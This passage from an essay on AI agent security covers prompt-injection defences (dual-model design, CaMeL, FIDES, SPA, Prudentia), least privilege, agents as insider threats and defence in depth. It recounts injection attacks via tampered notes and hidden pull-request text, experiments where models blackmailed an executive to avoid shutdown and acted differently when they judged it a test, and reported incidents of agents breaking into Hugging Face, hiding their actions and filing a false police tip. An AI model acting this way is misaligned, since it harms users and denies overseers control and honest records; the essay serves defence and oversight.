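One way around this is to keep the model that makes decisions from reading any outside text. The programmer Simon Willison had already proposed such a design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), though he called it "pretty bad" and could not improve on it. In his design, a privileged model takes the user's request and may use tools, while a quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

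If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model has the controller fetch the email. The controller stores the text under a name such as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model has the controller show $VAR2 to the user. An instruction injected in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the model that can send or delete mail.

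The design has a gap, which researchers at Google DeepMind found while developing their own system, CaMeL. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) retells their example, in which a user asks an agent to send Bob a document and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the notes and extracts the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, it may return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model will then follow the steps the user wanted but send the document to the wrong address.

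CaMeL therefore also tracks the source of each value. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter does the tracking as it runs the program. Bob's address came from the notes, so it is no more trustworthy than they are. A policy might let the agent email recipients the user already trusts but require it to ask the user before emailing anyone else.

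FIDES hides text in the same way, but only when reading it would restrict the context further. The planning model can still open a hidden item, which then restricts the context. It can also send a narrow query to a quarantined model. For example, if the user wants any meeting requests in the mail added to a calendar, the first query checks whether there is one and allows only yes or no as an answer. A policy may let the agent act on that answer, since a single bit is too small to carry an instruction. A second query extracts the date and the names, which go to the calendar without passing through the planner. An attacker can still add a false meeting to the calendar, but cannot turn the request into a bank transfer.

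### What the tests found

All three later studies used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Costa and colleagues paired these tasks with 36 attacker goals, such as making the agent leak data, and planted instructions for achieving them in material the agent would read.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) tested a stricter design. Its planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and a checker follows the labels through every step and branch. If a step breaks a rule, SPA rejects the whole plan and doesn't let the planner try again. SPA also keeps the labels on stored results. If an agent saves a doctored invoice on Monday and the user says "pay the invoice we discussed" on Tuesday, the account number on it is still labeled untrusted.

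FIDES's completion rates in the table are simple averages over the four environments. Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o for these runs, while Girrens and Wang used the small model GPT-5.4-nano, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 0 | 42% |
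| FIDES, checks switched off | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, label checks | 0 | 50% |
| SPA, checks switched off | 4 of 949 | 53% |
| SPA, label checks | 0 of 949 | 29% |

The label checks stopped every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Hiding text let it complete some of the lost tasks, and this helped more with a better model. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks, compared with 8 points more with GPT-4o.

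In SPA, fixing the plan in advance accounted for nearly all of the reduction in successful attacks. The label check prevented only four more, all in the banking tasks, and stopped about 53 per cent of runs. These results probably understate the check's value, because the benchmark's attacks mostly try to give the agent new instructions. Label checks matter more against false values, such as a changed account number, which a fixed plan does not stop. When Girrens and Wang spread each task over several requests to test stored data, the checks reduced task completion from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent.

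Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom had worked on FIDES, object to how such comparisons measure the usefulness lost to protection. Commercial agents usually ask a person before any consequential action, so an unprotected agent that completes 84 per cent of its tasks does so with somebody approving its actions. They consider it fairer to compare how much each agent can do without asking. With the model o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks on its own. Label checks raised this to 35.5 per cent, because the agent needed approval only for calls that failed a check, and FIDES reached 50.1 per cent.

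Their own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1 per cent. It is built on FIDES, but gives the planning model the labels and policies and requires it to justify opening any hidden text. The model can then avoid steps that would restrict it later. With another model, o4-mini, and with people able to approve exceptions, Prudentia completed 73.2 per cent of tasks and FIDES 75.7 per cent, but Prudentia needed about half as many approvals.

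On WASP, a second benchmark with 84 attack cases on imitation GitLab and Reddit sites, attackers diverted an ordinary agent in 15 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and an agent can do either without reading what strangers have written.

The argument about approvals is a good one if people would otherwise check each action properly. Willison doubts they would, and expects users to click "OK" as fast as possible. People are more likely to read an agent's questions when it asks fewer of them. Even so, SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* reported in 2026 that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or the two-model design.

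### The label that only climbs

Some tasks failed because the model made mistakes. In one Slack task, the agent fetched a list of channels it did not need and so made its own context untrusted. But in many of the failures, the rules worked as intended. In several banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker wants it to do. No label rule can allow the legitimate instructions and block the attacker's without more information about the file.

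Labels also became more restrictive in ADEPT-50, but the problem is worse with a language model because nobody can yet reliably tell which parts of the input influenced which parts of the output. The safe assumption is that every part of the input influenced all of the output. Researchers have tried rerunning the model with only the items that seem to matter, which can give a similar answer with a less restrictive label.

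Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated groups of agents, without using a language model, to see how far good system design could help. Some tools brought in sensitive data, and any agent that received such data kept the higher label from then on. The researchers measured loss as the share of tool calls that ended up with the high label. With five agents and four sensitive tools in a 20-step task, the loss was about five percentage points higher when every message went through a coordinator than when agents talked directly. Using more agents, or giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them, reduced the loss.

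However, more agents mean more connections to watch. If every agent can talk to every other, five agents have 10 connections and twenty have 190. Even the ideal layout for each task did not stop the labels from spreading. Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers also need a way to lower labels safely.

Prudentia lets the planning model ask the user to endorse an untrusted item, after which the item counts as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out an equivalent for secrecy, because whether to release private information depends on who will receive it and why. Instead, the user approves each action that would release it.

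*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) instead has a separate model call decide whether to lower the label. That model sees only the protected records and the proposed output, and may lower the label only if the two are unrelated in meaning. This is convenient, but it makes a language model the guard again. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that nobody can prove such a guard will apply the intended policy, and that attackers can write text to fool it. A yes-or-no answer, as in FIDES, is safer because its format limits what can get through, but it suits only simple questions. For anything else, a person probably has to decide, as a security officer did with ADEPT-50's files.

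### What the rules need in order to work

The flow rule transfers well in one respect: it does not depend on the agent's motives. If the salary file may go only to payroll staff, the rule applies equally whether the model tries to send it elsewhere because of an injected instruction, a misunderstanding or some aim of its own. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* claims this advantage for checks outside the model in general, provided that every route out passes through them.

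The systems researchers have built do not go quite so far. FIDES and Prudentia defend against outsiders, and their designers assume that the planning model is honest. Prudentia lets an agent send data if the call satisfies either of the two rules. In a trusted context, the model may therefore send a secret file to anyone, on the assumption that the user wanted it. An operator who distrusts the model has to require every call to satisfy the rule about readers. FIDES also leaves covert channels open, because an outsider may learn something by seeing which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference, the stricter definition from the 1980s, but decided that it would forbid too much.

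The rules also need correct labels. In their test of FIDES, Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every type of field that the benchmark's attackers used. That is reasonable for testing the checks, but a company does not know in advance where attacks will come from. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw* (2026) describes the effect of a single omission. Microsoft's software for connecting agents to its Azure DevOps programming service marked outside text from wiki pages and build logs as untrusted, but not text from the descriptions of proposed code changes. Researchers hid an instruction in such a description, and an agent reviewing the change copied a confidential page to where the attacker could read it. The marking was only a hint to the model, but a label system with the same omission would have treated the text as trusted. A human reviewer would not have helped much,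 because the web page did not display the hidden text. Anyone who endorses an item therefore needs to see exactly what the model will see.

A harder problem is that harmless items can become sensitive in combination, yet FIDES treats any combination of public items as public. Suppose all employees are allowed to see the chief executive's travel dates, the lawyers' room bookings and a list of visitors from a rival firm. An agent that reads all three may write a sentence revealing a planned merger. The intersection of the three reader lists is still all employees, so FIDES will let the agent send the sentence to any of them.

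The Ware task force had noticed that a result can be more secret than the data used to calculate it, and gave a weapon's range as an example. SPA partly addresses this by letting an administrator give a tool's output a higher secrecy level than its inputs. That would work for a program that calculates weapon ranges, because somebody can foresee the result, but an agent may combine almost any data. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, found no method that combines the protections on separate steps into a guarantee for the whole task. Because a label check covers only one call at a time, it can miss someone collecting the pieces of a secret, which an experienced registry clerk might notice.

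Much of the military scheme has no counterpart here. A government grants a clearance after investigating a person's background and character, then relies on the result for years. FIDES uses a context label that records only what the model has read, like ADEPT-50's high-water mark, and does not vet the model itself. The label resets to its starting value with each new session. In this respect agents are easier to manage than officers, who can't erase what they have read from their memories. An agent with permanent memory loses this advantage unless its memory keeps the data's labels, as SPA's does.

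Secrecy oaths and punishment are meant to stop people from revealing what they know. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to an oath is training the model to keep secrets, and punishment has no equivalent. Both still apply to the people around the agent, such as the manager who approves a release and the payroll clerk who receives the file. FIDES can ensure that the file goes only to the clerk, but it can't control what the clerk does with it.

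## Need-to-know, least privilege and the AI agent as an insider

An insider is someone who does harm with access that the organisation granted, such as a payroll clerk who legitimately receives a salary file and then sells it. Labels and clearances do not stop insiders, because they are authorised to have that access. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985 and passed two lie-detector tests before the FBI arrested him in 1994.

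### How a secret service limits one person

Secret services vet candidates before granting a clearance, looking into their debts, foreign contacts and past conduct, and repeat the vetting every few years. Need-to-know then limits what a cleared officer may see. The most dangerous acts require two-person control, so that nobody can carry them out alone. A registry logs who took out which file and when, which gives investigators a list of names to start from after a leak. The service can also withdraw access when an officer changes posts or comes under suspicion.

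Vetting is a judgement about the person. The other measures limit the damage in much the same way whether the officer is a spy, a fool or the victim of a threat, and nobody has to know which.

Organisations often forget to apply need-to-know and least privilege to the people who run their computer systems. Edward Snowden, who took many secret documents from the NSA in 2013, was a contractor with a system administrator's access. The agency's director announced a two-person rule for administrators only afterwards.

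### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder turned precautions of this kind into eight general design principles for software. They offered the principles on the grounds that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. The best known is least privilege, under which programs and users alike "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They named the military's need-to-know rule as an example of it.

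Least privilege is broader than need-to-know because it covers programs as well as people, and changing or deleting data as well as reading it. Saltzer and Schroeder's main justification was that accidents and errors do less damage when a program can reach less. Least privilege also shortens investigations, because only the few programs that held a misused privilege need checking. In their airline example, a booking clerk may make and cancel reservations for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, but may not print the full passenger list. If the police want the list, the request has to go to a manager.

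Three of the other principles matter for agents. The default should be no access, because wrongly refusing someone usually leads to a complaint, while wrongly letting someone in may go unnoticed. The system should check every access, and designers should be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check. Where possible, a lock should need two keys, which different people or programs can hold, so that one accident, deception or breach of trust is not enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder gave bank deposit boxes and nuclear weapons as examples. Clark and Wilson's separation of duty later applied the same idea to purchasing and accounts.

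Saltzer and Schroeder were less sure about withdrawing access. If a file's owner discovers that it contains something sensitive while a colleague is using it, letting the colleague finish may be unacceptable, but cutting off access at once may ruin the colleague's work. They also had doubts about relying on logs, because a clever intruder on a computer can repair the damage and alter the record of it, while a thief who forces open a filing cabinet leaves it damaged.

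### Anderson's search for misuse in the logs

*Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) was a customer study by James P. Anderson Co., the firm of James Anderson, whose 1972 panel had proposed the reference monitor. The customer's computers already kept detailed logs, partly for accounting, and staff produced audit reports from them every week or month. Most of the reports went to the data-processing department, and they seldom went to the people responsible for the data. They were useful mainly for spotting attempts to open forbidden files. Anderson also wanted to use the logs to catch use that was "authorized but excessive".

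The method was to work out a normal range for each user, covering the time of day, the length of sessions, the programs and files involved and the amount of data, and then to look for departures from it. Anderson described three kinds of internal intruder, from the easiest to detect to the hardest:

- **The masquerader** uses somebody else's name and password. The computer cannot tell the two apart, but the intruder's use comes on top of the owner's, so it may show up as work at odd hours or an unusual volume of data.
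- **The legitimate user** misuses his or her own access. Someone who looks up two extra records or prints Snoopy calendars will escape notice, but someone who copies records in bulk should not.
- **The clandestine user** has seized control of the machine and can work below the level at which it keeps records. Anderson called this intruder "the little man who isn't there".

Anderson suggested countering the clandestine user by having separate parts of the system each keep their own log, preferably on a separate small computer, so that an intruder would have to subvert all of them. Separate logs would also take more work to read.

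Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* developed the idea into a general design that uses a statistical profile of each user's behaviour to detect abnormal use as it happens. Lunt (1988), in *Automated Audit Trail Analysis and Intrusion Detection*, surveyed the tools that followed and explained that organisations needed them because no combination of technologies can prevent legitimate users from abusing their authority, which leaves the audit log as the last line of defence.

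### The case for treating agents as insiders

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on whether 16 AI models from several developers could become insider threats. In the best-known experiment, a model working as an email agent at a fictional company read messages showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Instructions forbidding such conduct reduced the rate but did not bring it to zero.

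These figures are weak evidence of how often an agent would do this at work. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and they knew of no such case in real use. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was being tested, it blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. Anthropic later reported that newer Claude models had stopped blackmailing people in this test. That is encouraging, although a model trained after the test became famous may recognise it.

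The incidents of 2026 are stronger evidence. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Business Standard's *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that roughly 700 agents were involved and that they sometimes tried to hide what they had done. Other accounts put the number at more than a thousand. Nobody had asked the agents to do it, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. In another case, an Anthropic model sent the police a false tip about a homicide, according to Mijares Torres (2026) in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI*.

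On October 10, 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published an essay called "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era". (US federal agencies now have to call AI "super intelligence", and the term here does not imply abilities beyond the human.) Nadella argues that companies are giving models their most sensitive data and letting them take important actions, even though nobody can trace a model's behaviour to a particular piece of code, as engineers usually can with an ordinary program. Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models* quotes his central claim that companies should treat models as insider risks "not because they are necessarily malicious", but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised.

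This is the strongest form of the comparison because it does not assume that a model has motives. It also leads to specific advice, which NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* lists as seven principles from the essay. Among other things, a company should assume from the start that the model is compromised, have a second model or some other mechanism check high-impact recommendations, keep records that the model cannot tamper with, and prevent the model from ever granting itself permissions. An authorised person should be able to halt the model at any moment, even halfway through a job. Microsoft supplies AI models and infrastructure to other companies and would benefit if customers took this advice, but that does not affect whether the argument is sound.

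### Microsoft's draft code

Four weeks earlier, on September 14, Microsoft had published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds itself. The code sets out how a model should behave, while Nadella's essay concerns the controls around it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that a model must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down. It must stay within its authorised scope, use only the access its task needs, and stop working when its authorisation expires. It may not set its own goals, widen its access or hide traces of its actions from auditors. The code ranks above the policies of the company operating the model, which rank above the user's instructions, and neither operators nor users can switch off the rules on human control. If a model cannot finish a task without breaking a rule, Microsoft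 expects it to fail the task.

Much of this resembles the standing orders of a well-run registry. Like an oath of secrecy, though, the code works only if the party bound by it complies. According to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*, Microsoft calls the code a "north star" and concedes that written objectives alone cannot ensure that a model follows them. The company had not yet trained any model on the draft, and it plans to use a revised version from 2027. Nadella tells companies not to rely on assurances from model makers, which include Microsoft. A customer should therefore want both a model trained to accept shutdown and a switch that works if that training has failed.

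### What one agent can reach

Suppose an accounts manager at a wholesaler asks an agent to find the March invoices from one paper supplier and enter them in the ledger as drafts. The quickest setup is to let the agent use the manager's login. The alternative is to give it access for this task only. The comparison below uses plausible numbers for a mid-sized company.

| | Manager's own access | Access for this task |
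|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent can read | 40,000 | 12 |
| Shared files it can read | 15,000 | none |
| Ledger accounts it can change | 300 | 1, drafts only |
| Payments it can make | any up to £10,000 | none |
| People it can write to | anyone | nobody |
| When the access ends | when somebody remembers to remove it | after 15 minutes |

With the manager's login, the agent can read 55,000 items, more than 4,500 times as many as the task requires. If one of the 12 emails contains an injected instruction, the attacker can try to obtain any of those items and has a way to send them out. With the narrow access, the attacker can at most put a false entry in the drafts. That is still a danger because the access limits wouldn't stop an invoice with a changed account number, so someone has to compare the draft with the supplier's known details before paying.

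The narrow version can run on OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to another. The manager approves the request, and the company's authorisation server issues a token, a record that it signs so that any alteration can be detected. The token can name the agent, the manager it works for, the permitted actions and the expiry time. The agent presents the token with every call, and the mail server checks the signature, expiry time and permissions before it returns anything.

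Such a token stores the result of an earlier check, and Saltzer and Schroeder told designers to be suspicious of relying on stored results. Some servers accept a correctly signed token without asking the issuer whether it has been revoked. If the manager withdraws the agent's permission after five minutes, the token may keep working for another ten. Tokens that expire quickly limit this delay. Many agents instead use access keys that last for months, and these may sit unencrypted in settings files and logs, where a thief or another agent can find them.

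### What the public guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on this problem in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposed adapting the standards companies already use to identify people and programs. It initially limited the project to agents inside an organisation and left out agents from untrusted sources. The paper drew more than 600 responses.

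In August NIST followed with a post on habits it wanted companies to drop, which @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* summarises in Japanese. The first is lending an agent a person's login. This makes it hard to establish later who carried out an action, which matters legally for a bank transfer or a medical record. In Anderson's terms, every such agent is a masquerader, although it has the password owner's permission. NIST also warned that an agent may find passwords that somebody has left unsecured and use them to gain more access. The table above would then understate the agent's access, because it leaves out whatever those passwords open.

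NIST published ten design tenets on October 27. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from the person it works for but traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its actions should go into a record it cannot change, and people should be involved when the stakes rise. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST admits today's standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. A company that wants to comply will therefore have to build some of the missing technology itself or wait.

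Voluntary guidance from NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated October 16, chiefly addresses organisations that train or test agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these organisations should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the controls. The agencies recommend least privilege, machines that are used once and then discarded, a short list of permitted network addresses, and a way to terminate an agent quickly.

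### Where the comparison with an insider fails

Vetting works, to the extent that it does, because people's past conduct is some guide to their future conduct. The nearest equivalent for a model is testing, which is better in some ways. A developer can put a model through thousands of trials, far more than a person would tolerate, and the results apply to every copy. But an agent may switch to serving an attacker after reading instructions planted in a supplier's invoice, which a vetted officer would not do. A model also has no stable personality to assess. Its developer may replace it with a new version within months, and a company can change how it behaves by rewriting a paragraph of its instructions.

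Loyalty and fear do not carry over to AI agents either. Training may give a model dispositions that look like loyalty, but an operator has no good way to confirm that they will persist in an unfamiliar task. Threats could make matters worse. The closest thing to punishing a model is shutting it down or replacing it, and in Anthropic's experiment the prospect of shutdown helped lead models to blackmail.

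Suspending an agent is also less final than suspending an officer, because copies of the agent may still be running, as may other agents to which it has passed part of its task and permissions. The company can stop them all only if each permission includes a record of its origin. Copies weaken two-person control too, which works because it is difficult to deceive or corrupt two officers in the same way. Two copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so a text that misleads one will probably mislead the other. Nadella's advice to use a different model for the check helps, though different models can still share blind spots.

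It is sometimes unclear whether an agent that does harm is an insider. The October 16 guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed. If an attacker's injected text told the agent what to do, the agencies count the action as instructed. On that definition, the Hugging Face agents were the source of the trouble, while a hijacked assistant, like the AI tool that thieves took over at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, is closer to a stolen key. Investigators need this distinction because the remedy is to fix the model in the first case and to shut out the attacker in the second. Access controls work the same way in both cases, since a token that permits 12 emails permits the same 12 whoever is behind the request.

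### Logs and the emergency brake

Anderson's method of looking for unusual behaviour needs some adjustment for AI agents. An agent may work at any hour, and its volume of work can rise a hundredfold overnight for good reasons, so a profile of its habits is of little use. Narrow permissions partly make up for this. If a task requires 12 emails and the agent asks for a thirteenth, the refused request is a warning even if nobody knows what is normal for that agent. The clandestine user is the greater worry, because an agent with an administrator's rights on its own machine may be able to edit the log. The log therefore has to be kept somewhere else, as Anderson recommended. It also records only an agent's actions, not the reasons for them, and monitoring what models are doing and why has become harder as they have grown more capable.

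A supervisor needs more than a stop button to stop an agent. If an agent makes five calls a second and its supervisor takes two minutes to notice a problem and react, the agent will have made 600 calls by then. A stop button is therefore much more useful when combined with a rate limit, or with a rule that pauses the agent automatically after a certain number of deletions or payments. The supervisor also has to cancel the agent's tokens, halt the program, clear any queued work and find any copies of the agent. None of these steps should depend on the model's cooperation, whatever its code of conduct requires.

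Stopping an agent raises the same difficulty that Saltzer and Schroeder found with withdrawing access. An agent that halts between taking money from one account and adding it to another leaves the books wrong. Clark and Wilson's well-formed transactions prevent this, and an agent's tools need the same property if the agent is to be safe to stop at any moment. Without it, the person authorised to stop the agent will hesitate, which may be worse than having a stop mechanism that works slowly.

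### Tired approvers and unfinished tasks

Having a person approve everything an agent does soon wears that person out. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to review properly, the approver spends an hour and forty minutes a day reading requests, nearly all of them harmless. NIST's August post compares this to people who get so many login prompts on their phones that they start tapping "yes" without looking. Such approvals are themselves harmful, because the log then records that a responsible person authorised an action that nobody examined.

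NIST points to one alternative, a "flight plan" that a person approves in advance. The agent may do anything within the plan, and the system stops it if it strays. The person then has only one or two requests to approve, so they may actually read them. This approach suits the invoice task well because the manager knows beforehand which emails and which account are involved.

Least privilege suits open-ended work badly. If an agent has to find out why sales fell in March, neither it nor the manager can say in advance which files it will need. Booth and colleagues ask the public how to establish least privilege when an agent's "required actions might not be fully predictable". No good general answer has appeared. Microsoft accepts in its draft code that keeping models under control may reduce their capability or autonomy, and the tests of label checks on agents found that the checks can leave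 many tasks unfinished.

A reasonable compromise is to let an agent read widely but strictly limit what else it can do. The agent investigating the sales figures could read widely within the sales department's files, but it could not send anything out or change a record, and it would give its findings only to the manager who asked. It would still see more than it needed, so this is least privilege only in a loose sense. But if the rules make ordinary work impossible, employees will give the agent their own passwords, much as Nash and Poland feared office staff would borrow each other's. The agent will then have access to 55,000 items again, and the log will record its actions under an employee's name.

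## Defence in depth and whether the layers fail together

When an employee lends an agent a password, the company has to rely on other safeguards to catch a mistake. The point of defence in depth is to have those safeguards ready. The phrase comes from land warfare, where it means something different.

### Giving ground

An army that defends in depth holds its forward positions lightly and lets the enemy advance, but slows the advance and inflicts losses along the way. As the attackers move forward, their supply lines grow longer and they need more troops to hold what they have taken. The defender keeps reserves further back and counter-attacks once the advance has lost momentum. *Defense in Depth* (Small, 2011), a critique of the computing version, gives the example of the German army in the First World War, which replaced its continuous front trench with a zone of strongpoints hundreds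 of yards deep.

Military defence in depth needs land the defender can safely give up, troops in reserve and the means to strike back. It also depends on attacks weakening with distance, an effect theorists call the loss of strength gradient.

A company that defends its computers in depth puts several different safeguards between an attacker and its data. It might filter incoming traffic with a firewall, require a password and a code from a phone, encrypt its files and log every access. Unlike an army, the company can't give up ground to slow an attacker, because a thief who reaches the customer list can copy it in seconds.

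### The castle brochure

The US armed forces popularised the phrase "defence in depth" in computing around 2000, partly by comparing the idea to a medieval castle. *Defense in Depth*, a 1999 article in IAnewsletter, made the comparison. Bradley Ashley, an Air Force officer, and Gary Jackson, an engineer, wrote the article. Both worked for the Joint Staff, which serves the heads of the US armed services. In February 2000 the Joint Staff issued a brochure by Jackson that developed the comparison with pictures.

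The pictures show how castles improved. In the eleventh century, a wooden keep on a mound could burn down. The stone keep of the twelfth century was stronger, but the defenders could not fight back from it. Builders then added round towers and overhangs from which the garrison could attack anyone near the walls. In the thirteenth century, they added a second wall, a wet ditch and a strong gatehouse. The Joint Staff drew two principles from this history: add and strengthen barriers, and give the defenders ways to fight back.

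The brochure was serious about the second principle. It lists counter-attacks among the possible responses to a break-in and compares them to a garrison's raids on its besiegers. Jackson (2001) later told a security mailing list that the need to keep finding ways to fight back was one of the brochure's key points. The Joint Staff also warned against using the same method on every barrier. An attacker who has beaten one barrier can probably beat an identical one behind it, so each safeguard's strengths should make up for another's weaknesses.

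In June 2000 the Department of Defense made defence in depth its policy for protecting information systems. By August 2001 it had a one-to-two-hour training course, *Information Assurance through Defense in Depth*, for everyone who used those systems.

The NSA wrote its own paper, *Defense in Depth*, at about the same time, and it doesn't mention the castle. The NSA argued that even the best products have weaknesses, which an adversary will find sooner or later, so an organisation should put several mechanisms in the way. Each must present "unique obstacles" and should detect attackers as well as block them. Against insiders, the NSA recommended physical security and vetting first, then access controls and audit logs. But its main example of layering was one firewall inside another. The inner firewall may apply finer rules, but if both run the same software, the same flaw lets an attacker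 through both. In the NSA's version, reacting to an attack means detecting it, working out what it threatens and restoring services, and no longer includes striking back.

### The charge of failure

By 2011 layered defences were standard, but break-ins continued. Small listed recent victims, among them Sony, the security company RSA, and Citigroup, where hackers exposed the data of more than 360,000 customers, and argued that computing had kept only the layers of the military strategy. Attackers are as effective from the other side of the world as from nearby, and are often beyond the reach of the police. A company that struck back would break the law and probably provoke more attacks. The attacker therefore never has to give up, while the defender pays for more and more products and the staff to run them. Small thought that in computing the defender runs out of resources first, whereas in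 land warfare the attacker is supposed to.

A US government committee on cyber security research commissioned a workshop that year to challenge the assumption that defence in depth was a smart investment. Bingman's 2016 article in a US Air Force journal, *C4ISR via Dark Webs*, quotes the committee as saying that the approach had failed against "all but the most elementary threats". Bingman largely agreed, but wanted to keep defence in depth for those elementary threats.

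This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a list of break-ins leaves out the attacks that the layers stopped, and neither critic compared the victims with similar organisations that had fewer layers. Small's point about distance is better because it doesn't depend on counting break-ins. A besieger who failed to take a castle lost men and weeks, whereas an attacker who fails to break into a network may lose almost nothing and can try again the same afternoon.

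An article in SecurityWeek defends the castle analogy by arguing that castles had more than walls. Garrisons kept troops in reserve and raided besiegers through small gates called sally ports, and there were inner walls in case the outer one fell. Each feature also countered a particular danger, with pits to stop ladders and moats to stop tunnels. A company can copy much of this by using several kinds of safeguard, dividing its network into separate enclaves and monitoring the traffic between them. This is sensible advice and close to what the Joint Staff had intended, but it does little to increase what attackers lose when an attack fails.

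The castle metaphor also encourages people to think of the enemy as outside. *Adopting Immunological Metaphors in Cybersecurity Applications* (Duncan, 2022) discusses the 2009 attack on Iran's nuclear centrifuges, in which malicious software bypassed nearly every defence and then spread unchecked through the internal network. Duncan compares this with Château Gaillard, a fortress in Normandy that fell to stealth. An AI agent is even more exposed, because its owner wants it to let in messages from strangers and read them.

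### Zero trust

Since about 2010 the usual defence against an enemy inside the network has been "zero trust", a name that John Kindervag of the research company Forrester popularised. Older networks gave a computer wide access simply because it was connected at the office. In a zero-trust network, each time a payroll clerk opens a file, the system checks the clerk's identity, the laptop's condition and the clerk's permission to open that file, whether the clerk is at head office or in a café. NIST published a reference description of zero trust in 2020, and in 2021 a presidential order required US federal agencies to plan a move to it.

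The idea is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that a system should check every access. It keeps the layers of defence but removes the trusted interior. This suits agents in one way, since an agent gets no extra access from running on the company's own machines. It does not stop prompt injection, because an agent that reads a planted instruction is still the right agent, on the right machine, with a valid token. The checks may also all depend on a single identity service, and an attacker who takes over that service can pass them all.

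### Holes that line up

Safety engineers also use the term "defence in depth", with a meaning closer to the computing one than the military one. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, mention nuclear power, where a plant needs reliable normal operation as well as monitoring and emergency plans in case something fails. The psychologist James Reason pictured such safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

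Engineers also brought a way to calculate how much protection another layer adds. If layers fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Dung and Mai consider ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, which is far less often than a single safeguard that fails 1 per cent of the time. But if the ten always fail on the same occasions, they fail together 10 per cent of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

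Most real systems lie somewhere in between, and even a small share of common failures can make the whole defence much less reliable. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several safeguards, such as a flood that reaches all of a plant's backup generators. Suppose that each layer still fails 10 per cent of the time, but a tenth of those failures (a fraction engineers call the beta factor) come from an event that disables all ten layers at once. Such events happen 1 per cent of the time, so the whole defence fails at least that often.

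| Ten layers, each failing 10% of the time | All ten fail together |
|---|---|
| Failures independent | 1 time in 10 billion |
| A tenth of each layer's failures have a common cause | 1 time in 100 |
| Failures perfectly correlated | 1 time in 10 |

Adding layers increases false alarms, because any one layer can block a harmless action. If each of ten independent layers wrongly blocks 5 per cent of harmless actions, together they block 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

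### Hard cases

Layers can also fail together when no single event connects them. In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program, so that one version's mistakes would not matter. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically that if some inputs are harder than others, such versions will fail together more often than the product rule predicts, even if the teams never communicate.

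Let q be the chance that a newly written version fails on a particular input. Two separately written versions both fail on that input with a chance of q × q. Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

chance that both fail = average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q

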